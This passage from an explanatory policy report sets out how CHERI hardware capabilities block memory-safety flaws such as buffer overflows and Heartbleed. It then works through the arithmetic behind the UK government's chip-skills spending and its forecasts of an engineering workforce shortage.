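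A program stores its data at numbered locations in memory. Many widely used programs are written in C or C++, languages that leave the programmer responsible for staying within the right locations. Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes for a user's name, at locations 1000 to 1015, and doesn't check how long the name is. If an attacker enters 40 bytes, the program copies all of them, and the last 24 overwrite whatever was stored at locations 1016 to 1039. If the overwritten data included the location of the program's next instruction, the attacker may be able to make the computer run their own instructions.

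Reading too far in memory is also dangerous. The Heartbleed flaw, discovered in 2014, let an attacker send a web server a short message and claim it was much longer. The server returned the message and up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. A similar flaw in an AI data centre could expose customers' conversations or parts of a valuable model.

Software usually finds a location in memory through a pointer, which on an ordinary processor is just a number. The processor can't check whether the program should be using that location. CHERI replaces the pointer with a "capability", which also records where the permitted area begins and ends, and whether the program may read its contents, change them or run them as instructions. In the example, the capability would cover only locations 1000 to 1015. When the program tried to write the 17th byte,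 the processor would block the write and stop the program, so the attacker's instructions would never run.

To stop an attacker from forging a capability with wider limits, the processor keeps a hidden one-bit tag for each capability. If a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and no longer accepts the capability. A program can make a new capability from one it already has, but only with the same or narrower limits.

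CHERI protects less completely against another common mistake, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. The old capability still has valid limits, so the operating system has to search for these capabilities and cancel them. The tags make them easy to find, but the search takes time. CHERI also can't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password.

DSIT's *Unlocking CHERI adoption* (2025), a notice to possible contractors, says the technology closes off flaws "exploited in 70% of cyber attacks". This may be a misstatement of a better-known figure from Microsoft, which has reported that about 70% of the security flaws it fixes each year involve memory safety. That is a share of flaws, not of attacks, many of which begin with a stolen password or a deceptive email. CHERI would still be very valuable if it removed most of these memory-safety flaws.

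Researchers at Cambridge University and SRI International, an American institute, began work on CHERI in 2010, and Arm has built a prototype processor that uses it. The main obstacle now is getting companies to adopt CHERI. Capabilities are twice as long as ordinary pointers on a modern processor, so programs need somewhat more memory. Developers must also recompile their software and change some of it. Chipmakers don't want to add a feature that little software uses, and software companies don't want to adapt their programs for chips that customers can't buy.

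DSIT tried to break this deadlock in 2025 with a proposed contract worth £800,000, so £18m is a large increase. But most work on CHERI has been on general-purpose processors, and AI chips are designed very differently. The programme's first results may therefore protect the ordinary processors in an AI server better than the chips that run the model.

Part of the £18m will pay for a Secure Hardware Lab, where companies can develop products that are harder to attack. lowRISC, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge, will run the lab. The company has made a small development board with a CHERI processor, and it started OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that Google uses. ARIA credits some of the people behind CommonAI with OpenTitan too, so the two new laboratories draw on some of the same expertise. It isn't yet clear how much of the £18m the Secure Hardware Lab will get or how companies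 will apply to use it.

### What the £80m for skills pays for

The £48m semiconductor skills programme will raise the number of undergraduates receiving bursaries in subjects such as electronic engineering and materials science from 300 in 2025–26 to 400 in 2026–27 and 500 in 2027–28. If each year's bursaries go to different students, 1,200 will benefit over the three years.

The schools programme begins in January 2027. The UK Electronic Skills Foundation, a charity, will spend £3m to reach at least 30,000 pupils and 1,500 teachers, according to the Cabinet Office. That is about £100 per pupil, ignoring the teachers. It could be a cheap way to interest teenagers in a subject few of them encounter at school, but it will do almost nothing to increase the supply of graduates by 2030. A pupil in the first year of sixth form in January 2027 would start university in 2028 and finish a three-year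 degree in 2031.

A new doctoral centre in chip design will get £12m. At a guess, a PhD costs roughly £150,000 in living expenses, fees and research, so the centre could train about 80 people. Most will finish after 2030, since a PhD usually takes about four years.

The remaining £20m will support 500 British PhD students through TechFirst, a wider government skills scheme. The average of £40,000 each will top up other funding. Many of these students would have done a PhD anyway, though the money may persuade more British graduates to choose one over a job. DSIT described their subjects only as "strategically critical fields", so some of the students may never work on chips.

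DSIT did not state a sum for technicians. It promised to work with employers to review apprenticeships and other training, and to help exceptional foreign engineers with visas and relocation. This leaves a gap, because people in the industry told TechWorks they were short of technicians, equipment engineers and mid-career staff. A new graduate can't replace an engineer who has spent 15 years checking chip designs. Employers also complained about the cost of hiring in Britain, and suggested that Irish grants can make expanding a team up to 25% cheaper.

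### How many engineers Britain needs

DSIT forecasts a shortage of 10,400 workers across all types of job by 2030, assuming the industry grows by 7% a year. It blamed an ageing workforce, too few students in the right subjects, and the small share of those students who go into the industry.

The main steps behind the shortage figure of 10,400 can be roughly reconstructed from an official workforce study that the Council for Science and Technology used. Just over 10,000 workers, or 39% of the workforce, were due to retire within 15 years, which implies a workforce of about 26,000. (The sector study's figure of 16,350 is lower because it counts only specialist companies.) Growth of 7% a year for five years would create about 10,300 jobs, and a third of the retirements would open up another 3,400. A shortage of 10,400 would mean the industry could fill only about 3,300 of these 13,700 jobs.

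The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Employment at specialist companies has recently been rising by only about 4% a year. At that rate, growth would create about 5,600 jobs, and the shortage would be roughly half as large. DSIT's forecast therefore assumes that the plan and other policies speed up the industry's growth.

The Council's estimate of 12,000 new people in five years covers only chip designers, defined broadly to include people who check designs or write low-level software.

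| Reason | New designers | How the Council worked it out |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of existing companies | 4,800 | 12,000 current designers, growing by 8% a year |
| Retirements | 2,100 | 64% of the 10,000 retirements are in design, and a third of those fall within five years |
| New AI chips | 5,000 | 50 products with 100 designers each |
| Total | about 12,000 | 11,900, rounded up |

The Council made a small mistake in the first line by adding 8% of the original number five times instead of compounding the 8% annual growth. Correcting this raises the number of new designers from 4,800 to 5,600, and the total to about 12,700.

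The estimate of 5,000 for new AI chips is more doubtful. It is based on each team designing one product in five years, but a team that finishes its first chip in three years will usually start another. Some of the new products would also come from existing companies, whose growth the Council had already counted. If each team designed two products, the requirement would fall by 2,500. It could fall further if AI takes over much of the design work, as Gavin Haynes expects.

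To estimate the supply of chip designers, the Council started with Britain's engineering students, who number about 180,000. It assumed that a third graduate each year and that 15% of those graduates studied electrical or electronic engineering, which gives 9,000 a year. If 10% of them become chip designers, Britain will gain 900 a year, or 4,500 in five years, which is 7,500 fewer than it needs.

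The 10% is also an assumption. Each extra percentage point would add 450 designers over five years, and a rate of 27% would meet the whole need. The Council also left out computer science graduates, some of whom could check designs or write low-level software.

The plan's funded places could fill only a small part of either gap. The following shares are upper limits, reached only if everyone finishes by 2030 and takes a job in the British chip industry that they would not have taken without the money. The last column includes the 1,200 bursaries, 500 TechFirst students and 80 students at the doctoral centre.

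| Estimate | People | Share filled by bursaries | Share filled by all funded places |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's shortage of workers by 2030 | 10,400 | 12% | 17% |
| The Council's need for new designers | 12,000 | 10% | 15% |
| The Council's need minus likely supply | 7,500 | 16% | 24% |

The bursaries will add far fewer than 1,200 chip designers. At the Council's 10% rate, about 120 of the 1,200 undergraduates would become chip designers without a bursary. If the bursaries raised that rate to 50%, which would be an excellent result, the industry would gain 480 designers, or about 6% of the 7,500 it lacks. The government could gain almost as many by persuading one more in every hundred electronic engineering graduates to go into chip design, and the salaries that chip companies can offer may influence that choice more than a bursary would.
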